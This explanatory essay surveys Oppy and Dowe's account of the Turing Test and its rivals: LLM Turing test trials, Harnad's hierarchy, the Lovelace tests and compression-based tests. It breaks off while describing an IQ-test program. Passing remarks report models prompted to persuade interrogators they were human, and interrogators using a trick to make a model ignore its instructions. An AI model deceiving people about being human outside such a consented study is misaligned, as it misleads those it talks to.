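# Graham Oppy and David Dowe on alternatives to the Turing Test, and compression as a test of intelligence

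## The Turing Test as Oppy and Dowe read it, and the contests that tried it

The mathematician Alan Turing proposed the Turing Test in 1950 to address the question of whether machines can think. An interrogator exchanges written messages with a person and a machine, both out of sight, and has to say which is which. Under Turing's proposal, a machine that misleads interrogators often enough can think. Philosophers and computer scientists have argued ever since about whether that follows, and several have designed other tests to replace it.

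Graham Oppy, a philosopher, and David Dowe, a computer scientist, both at Monash University in Melbourne, survey this argument in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *The Turing Test*. They defend Turing's test against most of its critics and describe, more briefly, the tests that others prefer. Dowe and the philosopher Alan Hájek separately proposed that a machine should have to hold a compressed representation of what it talks about, but the entry does not discuss their proposal.

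Oppy and Dowe published *The Turing Test* in April 2003 and made substantive revisions in 2005 and 2008. The 2008 version still ended with the Chinese Room, a well-known argument against the idea that computers can think. They later added some remarks on GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in 2020, and a short section that points readers to research on measuring intelligence with the mathematics of compression.

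### The game and the two claims

The three players in Turing's game communicate only by text, so the interrogator can't identify the other two by voice or appearance. The interrogator knows them as X and Y and may question them about almost anything. The machine tries to make the interrogator identify them wrongly, while the person tries to help the interrogator get it right. Turing first described a version without a machine, in which a man pretends to be a woman and the other player is a woman. He then asked whether the interrogator would "decide wrongly as often" once a machine took the man's place.

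Turing also predicted that in about fifty years computers would play so well that an average interrogator would have at most a 70 percent chance of making the correct identification after five minutes of questioning. Oppy and Dowe consider the percentage, the time and the number of exchanges adjustable, and think Turing fixed them only for this forecast, though some readers have treated it as the pass mark. In *The Turing Test*, the philosopher Diane Proudfoot (2024) similarly explains that Turing set no duration or number of rounds for the game, and that commentators still disagree about how to score it. Some use the 70 percent figure, some ask whether the machine does better than chance, and some compare the interrogator's record with the record in the man-and-woman game.

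Oppy and Dowe separate two claims that writers on Turing often confuse. Their Turing Test Claim is that success in a sufficiently demanding version of Turing's game is very good evidence of intelligence. Their Thinking Machine Claim is that a suitably programmed computer could succeed. The second name is a little misleading, since the claim leaves open whether a computer that succeeds would be thinking. The philosopher John Searle's Chinese Room argument shows why the distinction matters. Searle imagined someone who follows rules by hand to produce fluent answers in Chinese without understanding the language, and he concluded that running a program is never enough for thought. Oppy and Dowe reply that the game could be a good test even if Searle is right. It would fail as a test only if the laws of nature allowed a computer to simulate intelligence well enough to win, and Searle's argument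 does not show that they do.

A program that wins the game confirms the Thinking Machine Claim but provides little evidence for or against the Turing Test Claim.

### What a pass would be evidence of

Commentators have taken the Turing Test Claim in four strengths, and many of the standard objections work against only one of them.

On the most demanding reading, passing the test is both necessary and sufficient for intelligence. Hardly anyone has defended this reading, but the common complaint that the test is chauvinistic applies only to it. Intelligent aliens might fail because their conversational conventions are too unlike human ones, and a machine that refused to lie would fail as soon as the interrogator asked whether it was a machine. Neither case contradicts Turing, who never claimed that everything intelligent would pass.

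Other philosophers drop the claim that passing the test is necessary for intelligence but still hold that it is logically sufficient, meaning that nothing without intelligence could possibly pass. The usual counterexample is Blockhead, a being imagined by the philosopher Ned Block that behaves like a person by looking up every response in a stored table. On the weaker criterial reading, which Oppy and Dowe connect with a remark of Wittgenstein's, passing guarantees intelligence only in combination with other facts about the world, such as physical limits on how large a table anyone could store. Oppy and Dowe see a gap in this reading too, since ruling out one way of faking intelligence does not rule out others.

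They favour a probabilistic reading. Success raises the probability that the player is intelligent, and the size of the increase depends on how long the questioning lasts, how skilled the interrogator and the human player are, and how many independent sessions take place. Oppy and Dowe find this in Turing's own wording, which concerns the chances of an average interrogator. They give no formula, but the ordinary rule for updating odds shows what those variables do:

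odds of intelligence after a pass = odds before × P(pass if intelligent) / P(pass if not intelligent)

An unintelligent machine has a good chance of passing a short game against a careless interrogator, so a pass barely raises the odds that the machine is intelligent. Long games against capable people reduce that chance. Turing never explained how much confidence a given level of success should justify, and Oppy and Dowe concede that this leaves his test greatly underspecified.

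Oppy and Dowe also use the probabilistic reading to answer Selmer Bringsjord, a researcher in AI and logic who argued in 1994 that an unintelligent machine might pass by luck, even in a fairly long game against fairly expert people. They accept this objection to treating the test as a single event, but reply that enough long runs with different expert participants make the chance of a lucky success as small as one likes. For example, a mindless program with a one-in-five chance of fooling any given interrogator would fool ten independent interrogators in a row about once in ten million attempts.

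Repeating the test deals with the objection about luck, but it doesn't correct a mistake that all the interrogators share. If most people have the same wrong idea of how machines talk, a program that exploits that idea will keep winning. Only the requirement for varied and expert participants protects the test from this, and the recent experiments are weakest in meeting that requirement.

### Too hard, too narrow, too easy

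Oppy and Dowe ask, of the Turing Test and any rival, whether a machine that passes would be a useful goal for AI research, and what we could properly conclude about such a machine's mental capacities. A test can set a useful goal but be weak evidence of mental capacities, or the reverse. They group the critics mainly by the question about research goals, into those who find the Turing Test too hard, too narrow or too easy. Critics who find it too easy have proposed harder tests, such as Stevan Harnad's, which requires the machine to also sense and act in the world as people do.

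Robert French, a cognitive scientist, argued in 1990 that the test is too hard to be useful. He thought nothing could pass without the low-level mental associations that people pick up from living a human life in a particular culture, and that a few well-chosen questions would reveal when a machine lacked them. In one rating game he proposed, the interrogator asks both players how well "Flugblogs" would do as the name of a breakfast cereal, or "Flugly" as the name of a child's teddy bear. The interrogator might also ask whether a pen is better as a weapon than a grand piano is as a wheelbarrow. According to French, people from the same culture would largely agree, and the machine's answers would stand out.

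Oppy and Dowe doubt the data. At least one of them would not call a teddy bear Flugly, because of the slang word "fugly", and thinks small children might well be delighted to eat Flugblogs. They add that few interrogators would think of such questions, and that a machine able to learn might acquire the associations as children do. The last reply now looks the strongest, because language models learn from an enormous amount of human writing, which contains many of those associations.

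Keith Gunderson argued in 1964 that the test is too narrow. He compared Turing to a salesman who calls a vacuum cleaner "all-purpose" when all it does is suck up dust. Thinking, he argued, covers a range of abilities, and winning one game displays only one of them. Oppy and Dowe answer that conversation takes many abilities. To keep up a conversation under questioning, a player needs memory, some arithmetic, a grasp of the rules of games and a rough knowledge of politics. They find it inconceivable that a machine could be startlingly good at the game and bad at everything else. This seems right about the game at its best, but it assumes that interrogators use their questions to look for those abilities, which can be checked.

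### The Loebner Prize

The best-known attempt to stage the Turing Test was the Loebner Prize, an annual chatbot competition that ran from 1991 to 2019. According to *A Rigorous Turing Test* (Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues, 2025), the best program each year won a bronze medal and a few thousand dollars. A program could also win a silver medal and $25,000 for fooling half the judges in the three-player game, or a gold medal and $100,000 for passing a version that required a robot body. The games lasted between 5 and 25 minutes, depending on the year, and in the early contests the organisers restricted each conversation to a single topic. Oppy and Dowe called the event a "limited" Turing Test in their 2003 text, but had removed the word "limited" by 2008.

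Oppy and Dowe note that specialists disliked the contest, and cite the computer scientist Stuart Shieber, who criticised it in 1994, among those who found it embarrassing because no program could yet carry on a decent conversation for five minutes. They looked at a decade of transcripts and found the same weakness, as fairly unsubtle questions gave every entrant away. Programmers were aiming for the bronze medal, and the tricks that won it were unlikely to lead to a program that could pass the Turing Test. Nobody had won silver or gold when the competition ended.

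PC Therapist fooled 50 percent of judges in 1991, and Cleverbot did better still at a demonstration in 2011. In 2014 the organisers of an event for the sixtieth anniversary of Turing's death announced that Eugene Goostman had passed the Turing Test by fooling 33 percent, just enough to satisfy the 1950 forecast. Oppy and Dowe discount all three results because the trials were too small to give strong grounds for a conclusion about the average interrogator, and because meeting Turing's forecast is not the same as passing his test. Temtsin and colleagues also point out that Goostman's makers presented it as a thirteen-year-old Ukrainian boy, which may have led judges to forgive its poor conversation.

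Nicola Damassino proposed a different test in 2020, arguing in part that the Turing Test attracts projects designed mainly to fool judges. Oppy and Dowe reply that this gaming discredits the competitions but not the test, since everyone knows that the prizes go to programs that clearly do not pass. This is a fair defence where the Loebner Prize is concerned, but it would be less convincing if a program won a properly run experiment by playing a character.

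### Language models in the game

The entry's remarks on language models are now out of date. Oppy and Dowe wrote that GPT-3 was not close to passing the test, since it neither perceived nor acted and its understanding was doubtful. They wondered whether GPT-4 or GPT-5 might do better once connected to senses and actions. These are odd grounds for a game that people play entirely in text, and later models did well at it through text alone.

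The early trials used an easier, two-player version in which the interrogator talks to one partner and guesses whether that partner is human. In *Who are you?*, Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026) summarise the largest trial, an online game in which over 1.5 million players had two-minute chats. Players identified their partner correctly in 68 percent of all games and in 60 percent of games with a bot.

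Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, cognitive scientists who worked together at the University of California San Diego, then ran the three-player game. They first released the study in 2025. The published version, *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026), also includes a replication with longer games. They recruited 126 undergraduates and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays research participants. Each person played eight rounds, four as interrogator and four as the human player. The interrogator had five minutes and saw both conversations side by side. Some models received only background information and a short instruction to convince the interrogator that they were human. Others also received the persona of a young, introverted person who knows internet culture and uses slang.

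Jones and Bergen were mainly looking for an absence of difference between machine and human. Patrick Hayes and Kenneth Ford had objected in 1995 that when judges in such experiments find no difference, they may not have looked hard enough. Jones and Bergen therefore included ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, to check that their interrogators could identify a weak machine. The table gives the share of games in which interrogators picked the machine as the human.

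| System in Jones and Bergen's experiments | 5-minute games | 15-minute games |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 73% | not in this study |
| GPT-5 with persona | not in this study | 59% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 56% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, short instruction | 38% | not in this study |
| GPT-4.5, short instruction | 36% | not in this study |
| ELIZA | 23% | 17% |
| GPT-4o, short instruction | 21% | not in this study |

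The five-minute figures come from 1,023 games and the fifteen-minute figures from 396, with 205 new participants. GPT-5 replaced GPT-4.5 in the longer games because OpenAI had withdrawn the older model. Interrogators chose GPT-4.5 over an actual person 73 percent of the time. The figures also show that the 1950 forecast would make a poor pass mark, since it requires a machine to win only 30 percent of the time. GPT-4.5 reached that without the persona, and ELIZA missed it by seven points.

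Jones and Bergen found that interrogators made small talk in 61 percent of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12 percent. The interrogators cited writing style more than any other kind of reason for their verdicts. Oppy and Dowe's answer to Gunderson needs interrogators who probe a wide range of abilities, and these mostly did not. The results support French slightly more than one might expect, because interrogators were most accurate when they typed something strange, such as nonsense words, or tried a standard trick for making a model ignore its instructions. Few did so, as Oppy and Dowe had predicted about French's rating games.

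In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen concludes that the test increasingly measures how humanlike a machine seems. Jones and Bergen resist the idea that the models won by superficial tricks, since in every game the machine had to seem more human than a real person did. This argument is only partly convincing, because a machine can win by writing in a manner that the person has no reason to adopt. Jones and Bergen allow that their human players might have matched GPT-4.5 if told to play the same slangy nineteen-year-old. The persona resembles Goostman's Ukrainian boy, but this test was better controlled, so Oppy and Dowe cannot blame a badly designed contest for the result.

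### Whether anyone has run Turing's test

Proudfoot wrote in 2024 that no reported test had met the conditions Turing specified. Jones and Bergen's study meets several that earlier tests missed, with two simultaneous conversations, no limit on topic and a large number of games. Temtsin and colleagues, whose team includes Proudfoot, maintain in an August 2026 version of their paper that the study still falls short. Jones and Bergen imposed a time limit, measured success against chance rather than against the man-and-woman game, and could not control what was happening around players at home.

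Temtsin and colleagues ran their own version at the University of Canterbury in New Zealand, in separate rooms and with no time limit. They staged 37 games with GPT-4-Turbo and 37 in which a man imitated a woman. The machine failed badly by Turing's comparison, because interrogators identified it in 36 of its 37 games but told the man from the woman in only 16 of the other 37, or 43 percent.

They suggest in their abstract that short time limits may explain the earlier successes, but their own data give this little support. Game length had no significant effect on whether the interrogator was right, and the untimed games with the machine averaged about 14 minutes, slightly less than the 15 that Jones and Bergen later allowed. The choice of model and instructions seems a better explanation. GPT-4-Turbo was old by 2026, and the experimenters had told it to write in formal language, almost the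 opposite of the persona that worked in San Diego. The dispute over scoring may not matter much either. In the fifteen-minute games, interrogators identified GPT-5 correctly 41 percent of the time and LLaMa 44 percent, close to the 43 percent for the man and woman in New Zealand. The comparison is rough because the participants were different, but on these numbers both models would be at about the level Turing asked for.

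So each of the newer studies meets only some of Turing's conditions. Temtsin and colleagues followed his instructions most closely but tested a weak player, while Jones and Bergen tested stronger players with a time limit. The obvious next experiment is an untimed game against a recent model with a good persona.

There is also disagreement about who should ask the questions. Turing said in 1952 that the interrogator should not be an expert on machines, and both teams used lay people. Oppy and Dowe think a pass is much stronger evidence when the interrogators are skilled. Jones and Bergen found no consistent advantage for participants who knew more about language models, but they did not recruit experts. Their suggestions for future tests include using experts, offering cash incentives and running games of an hour or more.

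Wellyanto and colleagues used interrogators with a different kind of expertise: they knew the particular person the machine had to imitate. The team built a system from ten years of one author's private messages and tested it on 20 of the author's friends and colleagues. In 7 of 10 rounds, the interrogators preferred the system to a friend imitating the author, and in 13 of 20 they picked the real author over the system. With so few rounds, neither result differs reliably from chance.

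## The Total Turing Test, the Lovelace Test and other harder tests

Language models now do well in Turing's game, so proposals to replace it with something harder matter more than they did when Oppy and Dowe surveyed them in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. They doubt that any of these tests sets a better goal for AI research than the Turing Test, but they say they will not argue for that view. Most of their comments concern a fault in one test, and a reader could accept every comment without agreeing that Turing's game is the better goal. They agree with Hayes and Ford that building artificial people should not be the central ambition of AI research, but they would keep it as one long-term goal among others.

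### Harnad's hierarchy

Stevan Harnad, a cognitive scientist at the Université du Québec à Montréal, proposed the Total Turing Test in papers of 1989 and 1991. To pass it, a robot must be indistinguishable from a person in everything it does, both in conversation and in the physical world, though it doesn't have to look human. Harnad's first reason for extending the test is that Turing's method compares what a machine can do with what a person can do, and a game played only in text leaves out every human ability that doesn't show up in writing.

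Harnad (2001), in *Minds, Machines and Turing*, arranged the possible tests in five levels.

| Level | What the machine must match | Harnad's assessment |
|---|---|---|
| t1 | One part of human ability, such as playing chess | Too many different mechanisms could do it |
| T2 | Everything a person can do in writing, for a lifetime | A program might pass without understanding anything |
| T3 | T2, plus everything a person can do with senses and body | The right level for cognitive science |
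| T4 | T3, plus the internal workings of the body and brain | More than anyone needs |
| T5 | T4, plus the same biological molecules | More than anyone needs |

Harnad sees these tests as a way of explaining the mind by building one. Many different mechanisms can play chess, so we learn little from a chess program about how people think. Far fewer mechanisms could do everything a person does, so a machine that did would be a much better candidate for an explanation.

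Harnad's T2 is also far stricter than any experiment so far. The machine has to correspond with any number of people for a lifetime, and he considers fooling 70 percent of people once scientifically meaningless. By that standard, Jones and Bergen's games, which lasted five minutes in the main study and fifteen in the replication, do not test T2.

Harnad defends stopping at T3 with a thought experiment. Someone has had nine close friends for forty years and learns today that engineers built all of them. Three match people only in their behaviour. Three more also have organs and nerves that work exactly like ours but are made of synthetic materials, and the last three are made of ordinary biological molecules. Harnad asks which of the nine could safely lose their civil rights, and expects the answer to be none. People never examine each other's brains before deciding that their friends have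 minds, so he sees no reason to require this for a robot. Brain science may help engineers build a T3 robot, but in his view only the robot's performance shows whether they have succeeded.

The thought experiment supports T3 over T4, but not over T2. Harnad admits in a footnote that people would also hesitate to switch off a lifelong pen-pal who turned out to be a computer. So he uses a different argument, taken from Searle, to separate T2 from T3.

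### How the Chinese Room is supposed to defeat T2

Searle meant his Chinese Room to refute the idea that running a program could amount to thinking. Harnad uses it more narrowly. Normally nobody can know for certain whether another being has a mind, because that would require being it, but Harnad thinks Searle found one exception. People who believe that the mind is a running program also believe that it doesn't matter what runs the program. So if a program that passed T2 in Chinese understood Chinese, anything that ran it would understand Chinese too. Searle could memorise the rules and run the program himself. He would then be the machine, and he could truthfully report in English that he understood no Chinese. Harnad calls this "Searle's Periscope" and concludes that no program understands just because it can pass T2.

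Searle's argument doesn't apply to a T3 robot because the robot needs more than a program. Its cameras turn light into signals and its motors turn signals into movement, and Searle can't carry out these physical processes by following rules for symbols. He could run the robot's program without becoming the robot, so his failure to understand would not show that the robot doesn't understand.

Searle's critics have long replied that the whole process might understand, even if the person carrying it out has no access to that understanding. Harnad grants that a second mind in Searle's head is logically possible but finds the idea too strange to take seriously. In another reply, Oppy and Dowe suggest that if someone put the hand simulation inside a robot with suitable sensors, and the simulation kept updating itself, it would become quite unclear whether the system lacked intelligence.

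Searle had already considered robots in 1980. He answered that the cameras could send him their readings as more symbols, which he would process without understanding them. This is a problem for Harnad. If a digital computer did all the work between the cameras and the motors, only the cameras and motors could explain why the robot understood and the program alone did not, and they seem unlikely to make so much difference. Harnad thinks a real T3 robot would probably need other non-computational parts too, but that is a prediction about engineering. Even if a robot escaped Searle's argument, that would not prove it understood, and Harnad accepts that no test could prove this.

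### Whether a body adds anything to the test

Oppy and Dowe's main objection is that the Total Turing Test may be redundant. Harnad himself thought that a machine would probably need robotic abilities to use language as well as people do. If he was right, any machine that passed the Turing Test could also pass the Total Turing Test. Oppy and Dowe credit this point to the philosopher Larry Hauser, among others. In *Reaping the Whirlwind* (1993), Hauser also found the proposal at odds with Harnad's claim that people have no evidence of consciousness apart from their own private experience. That claim implies that behaviour is no evidence of consciousness, so a harder test of behaviour wouldn't provide better evidence.

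Harnad replied that the objection conflates a hypothesis about language with a view about minds. His grounding hypothesis is that only something with T3 abilities could pass T2. His view about minds, which he takes from Turing, is that nobody has a better basis than these tests for crediting a machine with a mind. If the grounding hypothesis is true, T2 tests robotic abilities indirectly, and a pass counts in the machine's favour. If it is false, a bare program might pass T2, and Searle's argument would show that it had no mind. T2 would then mislead people only about bare programs. Harnad added that judges would find it easier to catch out a robot than a pen-pal, because they would have more evidence to judge. He also answered that a pass can never establish consciousness, but a failure can count against it.

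This reply is consistent, but it weakens the case for T3. If the grounding hypothesis is true, a long and searching T2 should lead to nearly the same verdicts as T3, and T3 mostly saves time. T3 is essential only if something without a body can pass T2, which Harnad thought unlikely.

### What language models do to Harnad's premise

Harnad (2012) still held this view in *Minds, Brains and Turing*, where he called the idea of passing T2 by manipulating symbols alone "probably a fiction all along". He argued that a pen-pal who never commented on the photographs people sent would arouse suspicion, and he doubted that anything could describe sensations credibly without ever having seen or touched anything. Oppy and Dowe seem to have assumed something similar about GPT-3. Language models have since learned from text to describe sensations convincingly, and many also accept photographs.

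In *Language Writ Large*, Harnad (2024) admits that ChatGPT surprised him but denies that it understands anything. He bases this on what he calls the symbol grounding problem, the problem of how words get connected to the things they refer to. In his account, people begin by learning directly from the world. For example, a castaway with only mushrooms to eat has to find out by trial and error which features mark the edible ones, and can then name the edible kind. Someone with enough words learned this way can learn others from definitions.

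Harnad and his colleagues looked for the smallest set of words from which a reader could work out the rest of a dictionary. They treated the dictionary as a network, with an arrow from each word to every word it helps to define, and found that the set had about 1,000 words. Anyone who knew what those words referred to could in principle learn the others by reading. Harnad thinks a language model has not connected even one word to the world, so a definition only leads it to more words that it can't connect to anything. The model can still teach a person a new word, just as a printed dictionary can.

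Harnad offers only what he calls hunches about why the models are so fluent. One is that sentences in very large numbers may resemble the world they describe in a way that no single sentence does. *Understanding AI* (2024) takes a similar idea much further, arguing that large amounts of text mirror the world and that language models already understand, in an elementary sense, what they write.

In December 2025 Harnad conceded that large language models pass T2, but he called it cheating. Harnad (2025), in *Category Learning, Turing Testing, LLMs & Symbol Grounding*, compares their training text to "a superhuman database of crib notes" written by people who had the necessary experience of the world. He was answering Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025), who argue in *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* that the models circumvent the grounding problem without solving it. Harnad agrees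 that the models lack grounding and mainly objects that "circumventing" is too kind a word for what they do.

If the models pass T2, the grounding hypothesis is false as Harnad stated it, because they passed without T3 abilities. Oppy and Dowe thought the Total Turing Test might be redundant because perhaps nothing could pass the Turing Test and fail the harder one, but a language model with no body that passed the Turing Test would be a counterexample. Harnad could save his hypothesis by insisting on the lifelong T2 he described in 2001, which no model has taken, but then he could not also say that the models pass.

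The accusation of cheating is hard to fit into a test of behaviour because it concerns how a model acquired its abilities, while T2 tests only whether the model has them. Someone could make the same complaint about a robot that passed T3 after training on a huge collection of recorded human movements, and Harnad has said that T3 is the final arbiter.

The same difficulty appears in *Can ChatGPT Be Grounded Top-Down?*, where Harnad answers a colleague who suggested giving a chatbot a robot body and letting it learn about the physical world from video. He says the robot would have to learn its first thousand or so words through its own trial and error, and that until then a language model would be "as useless as a bible to a baby". Engineers could test this prediction by building the colleague's robot. But if it passed T3, Harnad would have to treat it like any other T3 robot, however it had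 learned to speak.

### The Lovelace Test

Bringsjord, who had raised the objection about lucky passes in 1994, proposed the Lovelace Test in 2001 with Paul Bello and David Ferrucci. They believed that the Turing Test encouraged programmers to rely on tricks, and they wanted to test whether a machine could originate something. The name refers to Ada Lovelace, who wrote in 1843 that Charles Babbage's planned computer, the Analytical Engine, could do only what people knew how to order it to do. As Oppy and Dowe set out the test, an artificial agent passes if it meets three conditions:

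1. The agent produces an output.
2. The output comes from processes that the agent can repeat, and not from a chance hardware error.
3. The agent's designer, or someone with the designer's knowledge and resources, cannot explain how the agent produced the output by appealing to its architecture, knowledge base and core functions.

Suppose a programmer builds a story generator from a stock of characters, motives and plot rules, and it prints a mystery in which the detective turns out to be the thief. By printing the story, the generator meets the first condition. It meets the second if it produced the ending through its normal operation, which it can repeat, and not because a faulty memory chip scrambled the text. To meet the third, it must produce an ending that the programmer cannot explain even after studying the program's log. If the log shows that a rule for choosing the least suspected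 character picked the detective, the programmer can explain the ending and the generator fails, even if the ending came as a surprise.

Oppy and Dowe object that the third condition doesn't specify how detailed the explanation has to be. Nobody can explain in complete detail why a long, complex program printed 3.16 and not 3.17, so if the designer must explain every detail, any such program passes. If a rough account is enough, the designer can always say that the program took the input, did some processing and produced an answer. Then no machine would pass, but it would also be hard to maintain that people are ever creative, since the same account fits everything they do. Oppy and Dowe see no reason to expect a relevant difference between people and machines at any level of detail, and without one they consider the test trivial. They also worry that the test excludes creativity that depends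 on a genuinely random device. That seems less serious, since the second condition requires a repeatable process but need not require the same output every time.

The third condition suggests a partial reply. An explanation in terms of architecture, stored knowledge and core functions has to show why the program chose this ending over others, so a rough account isn't enough, but it need not list every step. The log in the example gives roughly the right kind of explanation. This standard works well enough for programs that people write by hand. It works badly for language models, because their developers know the architecture and the training method but usually can't explain at that level why a model chose a particular phrase. A dull sentence would therefore meet the third condition as easily as a brilliant one. A model could also stop passing the test when researchers learned more about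 how it works, even if its writing stayed the same.

Turing foresaw this kind of ignorance. In a passage that Oppy and Dowe quote, he wanted his test to admit machines whose workings their builders could not satisfactorily describe because they had used largely experimental methods. He treated this as an ordinary possibility in engineering, and it has happened with modern machine learning.

Mark Riedl, a computer scientist at Georgia Tech, dropped the requirement about explanation in his Lovelace 2.0 Test of 2014. A human evaluator picks a type of work, such as a story or a picture, and sets conditions for it in ordinary language. In one of Riedl's examples, the machine must write a story in which aliens abduct a boy and the girl he loves saves the world with the help of a talking cat. The machine passes if the evaluator accepts the result as a work of the right type that meets the conditions,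 and if a referee agrees that the task was not unrealistic for an average person. Evaluators can make the conditions harder until the machine fails, and the average number of rounds it passes is a score for comparing machines.

Lovelace 2.0 avoids Oppy and Dowe's dilemma, and it suits language models, which handle requests like the one about the cat every day. Its results would depend on how demanding the evaluators were. It also no longer addresses Lovelace's original concern, since a machine could meet every condition using methods its designer completely understood.

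### Tests of history, enquiry and company

Paul Schweizer proposed the Truly Total Turing Test in 1998. He argued that we can judge individual people intelligent from their behaviour only because we already know what human beings have achieved. Machines would first need to build a comparable record by developing languages, writing scientific treatises, composing symphonies and inventing games. The ordinary Turing Test could then be used to judge individual machines.

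Oppy and Dowe reply that it is not at all clear that people rely on such knowledge when they credit each other with intelligence. Small children, for example, treat their parents as intelligent without having heard of a symphony. Schweizer could answer that he is describing what justifies the judgment, not how people arrive at it. But the first people to invent a language were presumably already intelligent, and by his condition an observer could not have said so until their achievements had accumulated.

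In Damassino's 2020 test, the machine asks the questions. It has to carry out an enquiry, and judges compare its performance with a person's, check whether it succeeded and count how many questions it needed. Oppy and Dowe answer only his complaint about projects designed to fool judges. They don't discuss the merits of his alternative, though it has some. A machine can't bluff its way to a correct answer as easily as through small talk, and the number of questions gives a finer measure than a verdict of human or machine.

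Also in 2020, Kulikov proposed testing whether people find a machine worth engaging with. The idea came from online chess, where many people still prefer human opponents even though computers beat the best human players. People might likewise prefer to talk to each other even if machines could pass the Turing Test. Oppy and Dowe reply that the proposal depends on what makes a good conversational partner. If a partner has to keep up with its surroundings, as two people do when they watch a football match together, they see no direct path from GPT-3 to a good partner. If only androids could be good partners, they suspect that the test might measure little more than a bias in favour of human beings. A preference for the machine would be hard to interpret too, since people might prefer it because it flatters them or never gets tired.

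## Dowe and Hájek's proposal to require compression

Dowe and Hájek proposed that a machine should have to pass the Turing Test and also have "a concise, compressed representation of the subject domain", as Sanghi and Dowe (2003) quote the requirement in *A computer program capable of passing I.Q. tests*. Their proposal considers the machine's internal workings as well as its behaviour, while the tests that Harnad, Schweizer, Damassino and Kulikov proposed judge a machine only by what it does.

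In *David Dowe*, an annotated list of his publications, Dowe traces the idea to around the time of a talk he gave in February 1996. Dowe and Hájek wrote it up in a nine-page technical report, *A computational extension to the Turing Test* (1997), and called the 1998 conference version "A non-behavioural, computational extension to the Turing Test". The requirement is non-behavioural because two machines could give the same answer to every question even if only one of them met it.

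Suppose two machines can add any two whole numbers from 0 to 999. The first looks up each answer in a table with a million entries, one for every ordered pair. The largest sum is 1,998, so each entry takes 11 bits and the table takes about 11 million. The second machine runs a short adding program that might take a few hundred bits. Asking the machines to add numbers up to 999 would not distinguish them, but only the second has a compressed representation of addition. It can also add 1,000 and 1, for which the table has no entry.

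Many possibilities lie in between. Because the order of the numbers doesn't matter, an engineer could cut the table almost in half. A schoolchild can add with just the 100 sums of single digits and a rule for carrying.

### Blockhead

The most obvious machine for the requirement to exclude is Blockhead, a hypothetical machine that Block (1981) described in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*. Programmers list every conversation that people could type in an hour in which one party always replies sensibly. To keep that party's replies consistent, they might answer as Block's Aunt Bertha would. When the interrogator types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types its second sentence. After the interrogator's next sentence, it finds the conversations that begin with all three sentences and types the fourth sentence of one of them. It continues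 this way until the hour is up.

Block thinks this machine would reply sensibly to anything and still have "the intelligence of a toaster", because its programmers thought of every reply in advance. He compares it to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. The man's brilliant games are no evidence of his own brilliance.

Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the processing behind it. But he says that if Martians behaved like us and had very different psychological mechanisms, it would be chauvinist to call them unintelligent. He excludes only certain ways of producing the behaviour, and he admits he can't say much about what Blockhead lacks beyond a certain "richness" of processing.

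Dowe and Hájek's requirement suggests a more definite answer. In *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test* (2013), the Yale computer scientist Drew McDermott takes them to be demanding a program of reasonable size, which Blockhead is not. He gives the example of Aunt Bertha, whose husband is called Herb. An ordinary program can store that fact once and use it whenever someone asks. Blockhead's table doesn't contain the fact, only an enormous number of separate conversations in which the answer happens to be "Herb".

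The philosopher Daniel Dennett had put a similar idea to Block in 1978. He suggested that intelligence is the capacity to respond sensibly without an exponential explosion, in which the resources needed multiply with every extra step of the conversation. One of Block's three replies was that anyone who adds this condition has already conceded that internal processing matters. Dowe and Hájek would readily accept this, since they put "non-behavioural" in their paper's title.

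Block also found the condition ambiguous. If a machine only has to postpone the explosion for long enough, some economical version of his table might qualify. If it has to avoid the explosion, people might not qualify, because human thinking may only postpone it too. The compression requirement is less exposed to this problem because it compares the size of a representation with the subject it covers, and doesn't depend on what would happen in a conversation of unlimited length.

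Finally, Block imagined a computer that simulates a person by calculating the movements of every particle in the person's body. It could run for a decade on the same equipment it needed for an hour, so it avoids a combinatorial explosion, but Block thinks it is arguably not intelligent. He leaves the argument unfinished, and the intuition is much weaker than the one about the lookup table. The case shows that "compressed" needs interpretation. The simulator has a compact theory of physics, but any information it has about cookery exists only in the positions of simulated particles.

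### Minimum message length

Sanghi and Dowe connect compression with intelligence through inductive learning, inferring a general rule from particular data and using it on new cases. They list rote memory and deduction as other parts of intelligence but consider induction perhaps the most important. They argue that people count Newton, Darwin and Einstein among the great minds mainly because of the theories these scientists inferred.

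Dowe's preferred account of induction is minimum message length, or MML, which Chris Wallace and David Boulton introduced in 1968. Imagine sending some data to someone who knows the code but has not seen the data. The message first states a theory, H, and then gives the data, D, in a code that would be efficient if H were true. The best theory is the one that makes the whole message shortest:

message length = length(H) + length(D given H) = −log₂ P(H) − log₂ P(D | H)

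P(H) is the probability of the theory before anyone sees the data, and P(D | H) is the probability of the data if the theory is true. The logarithms appear because an efficient code gives shorter codewords to more probable things. Something with probability 1/2 takes one bit, and something with probability 1/8 takes three. An elaborate theory usually makes the first part of the message long, while a theory that fits the data badly makes the second part long.

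A sequence of 1,000 binary digits that alternates between 0 and 1 except for ten errors takes 1,000 bits to send literally. A two-part message might need only about 108 bits: 20 for the rule (an assumed figure), 10 for the number of errors and 78 for their positions, since there are about 2.6 × 10²³ ways to choose ten places out of a thousand.

The rule would still be worth stating if the data contained many more errors. With 100 errors, the message would be about 494 bits long, but with 500 it would be about 1,025 bits, slightly longer than sending the digits literally. That is the right result, because a rule that is wrong half the time doesn't describe the sequence.

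Anyone who receives the 108-bit message can also predict the next digit with about 99 percent confidence. A literal copy with no theory gives no basis for a prediction. Compression might therefore be a sign of learning, because a machine has to find a pattern in the data to shorten it a lot, and the pattern usually applies to new cases.

MML is a form of Bayesian reasoning. With a fixed list of candidate theories, the theory that gives the shortest message is always the most probable one given the data. Oppy's work in this area is about choosing between theories. He and Dowe published a short commentary on Bayesian inference in 2001, and in 2007 they and Steve Gardner defended MML against philosophers who thought that Bayesians could not explain the value of simplicity in science.

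### A program that took IQ tests

If induction is so central to intelligence, IQ tests might seem to measure intelligence better than conversation does, since many of their questions require finding the rule behind a sequence. Sanghi and Dowe wrote a program to take IQ tests, using about 960 lines of the scripting language Perl. It recognised the type of question from keywords. For a number sequence, it checked whether the numbers fitted one of a few familiar patterns, such as adding a constant, multiplying by a constant or adding the previous two terms.

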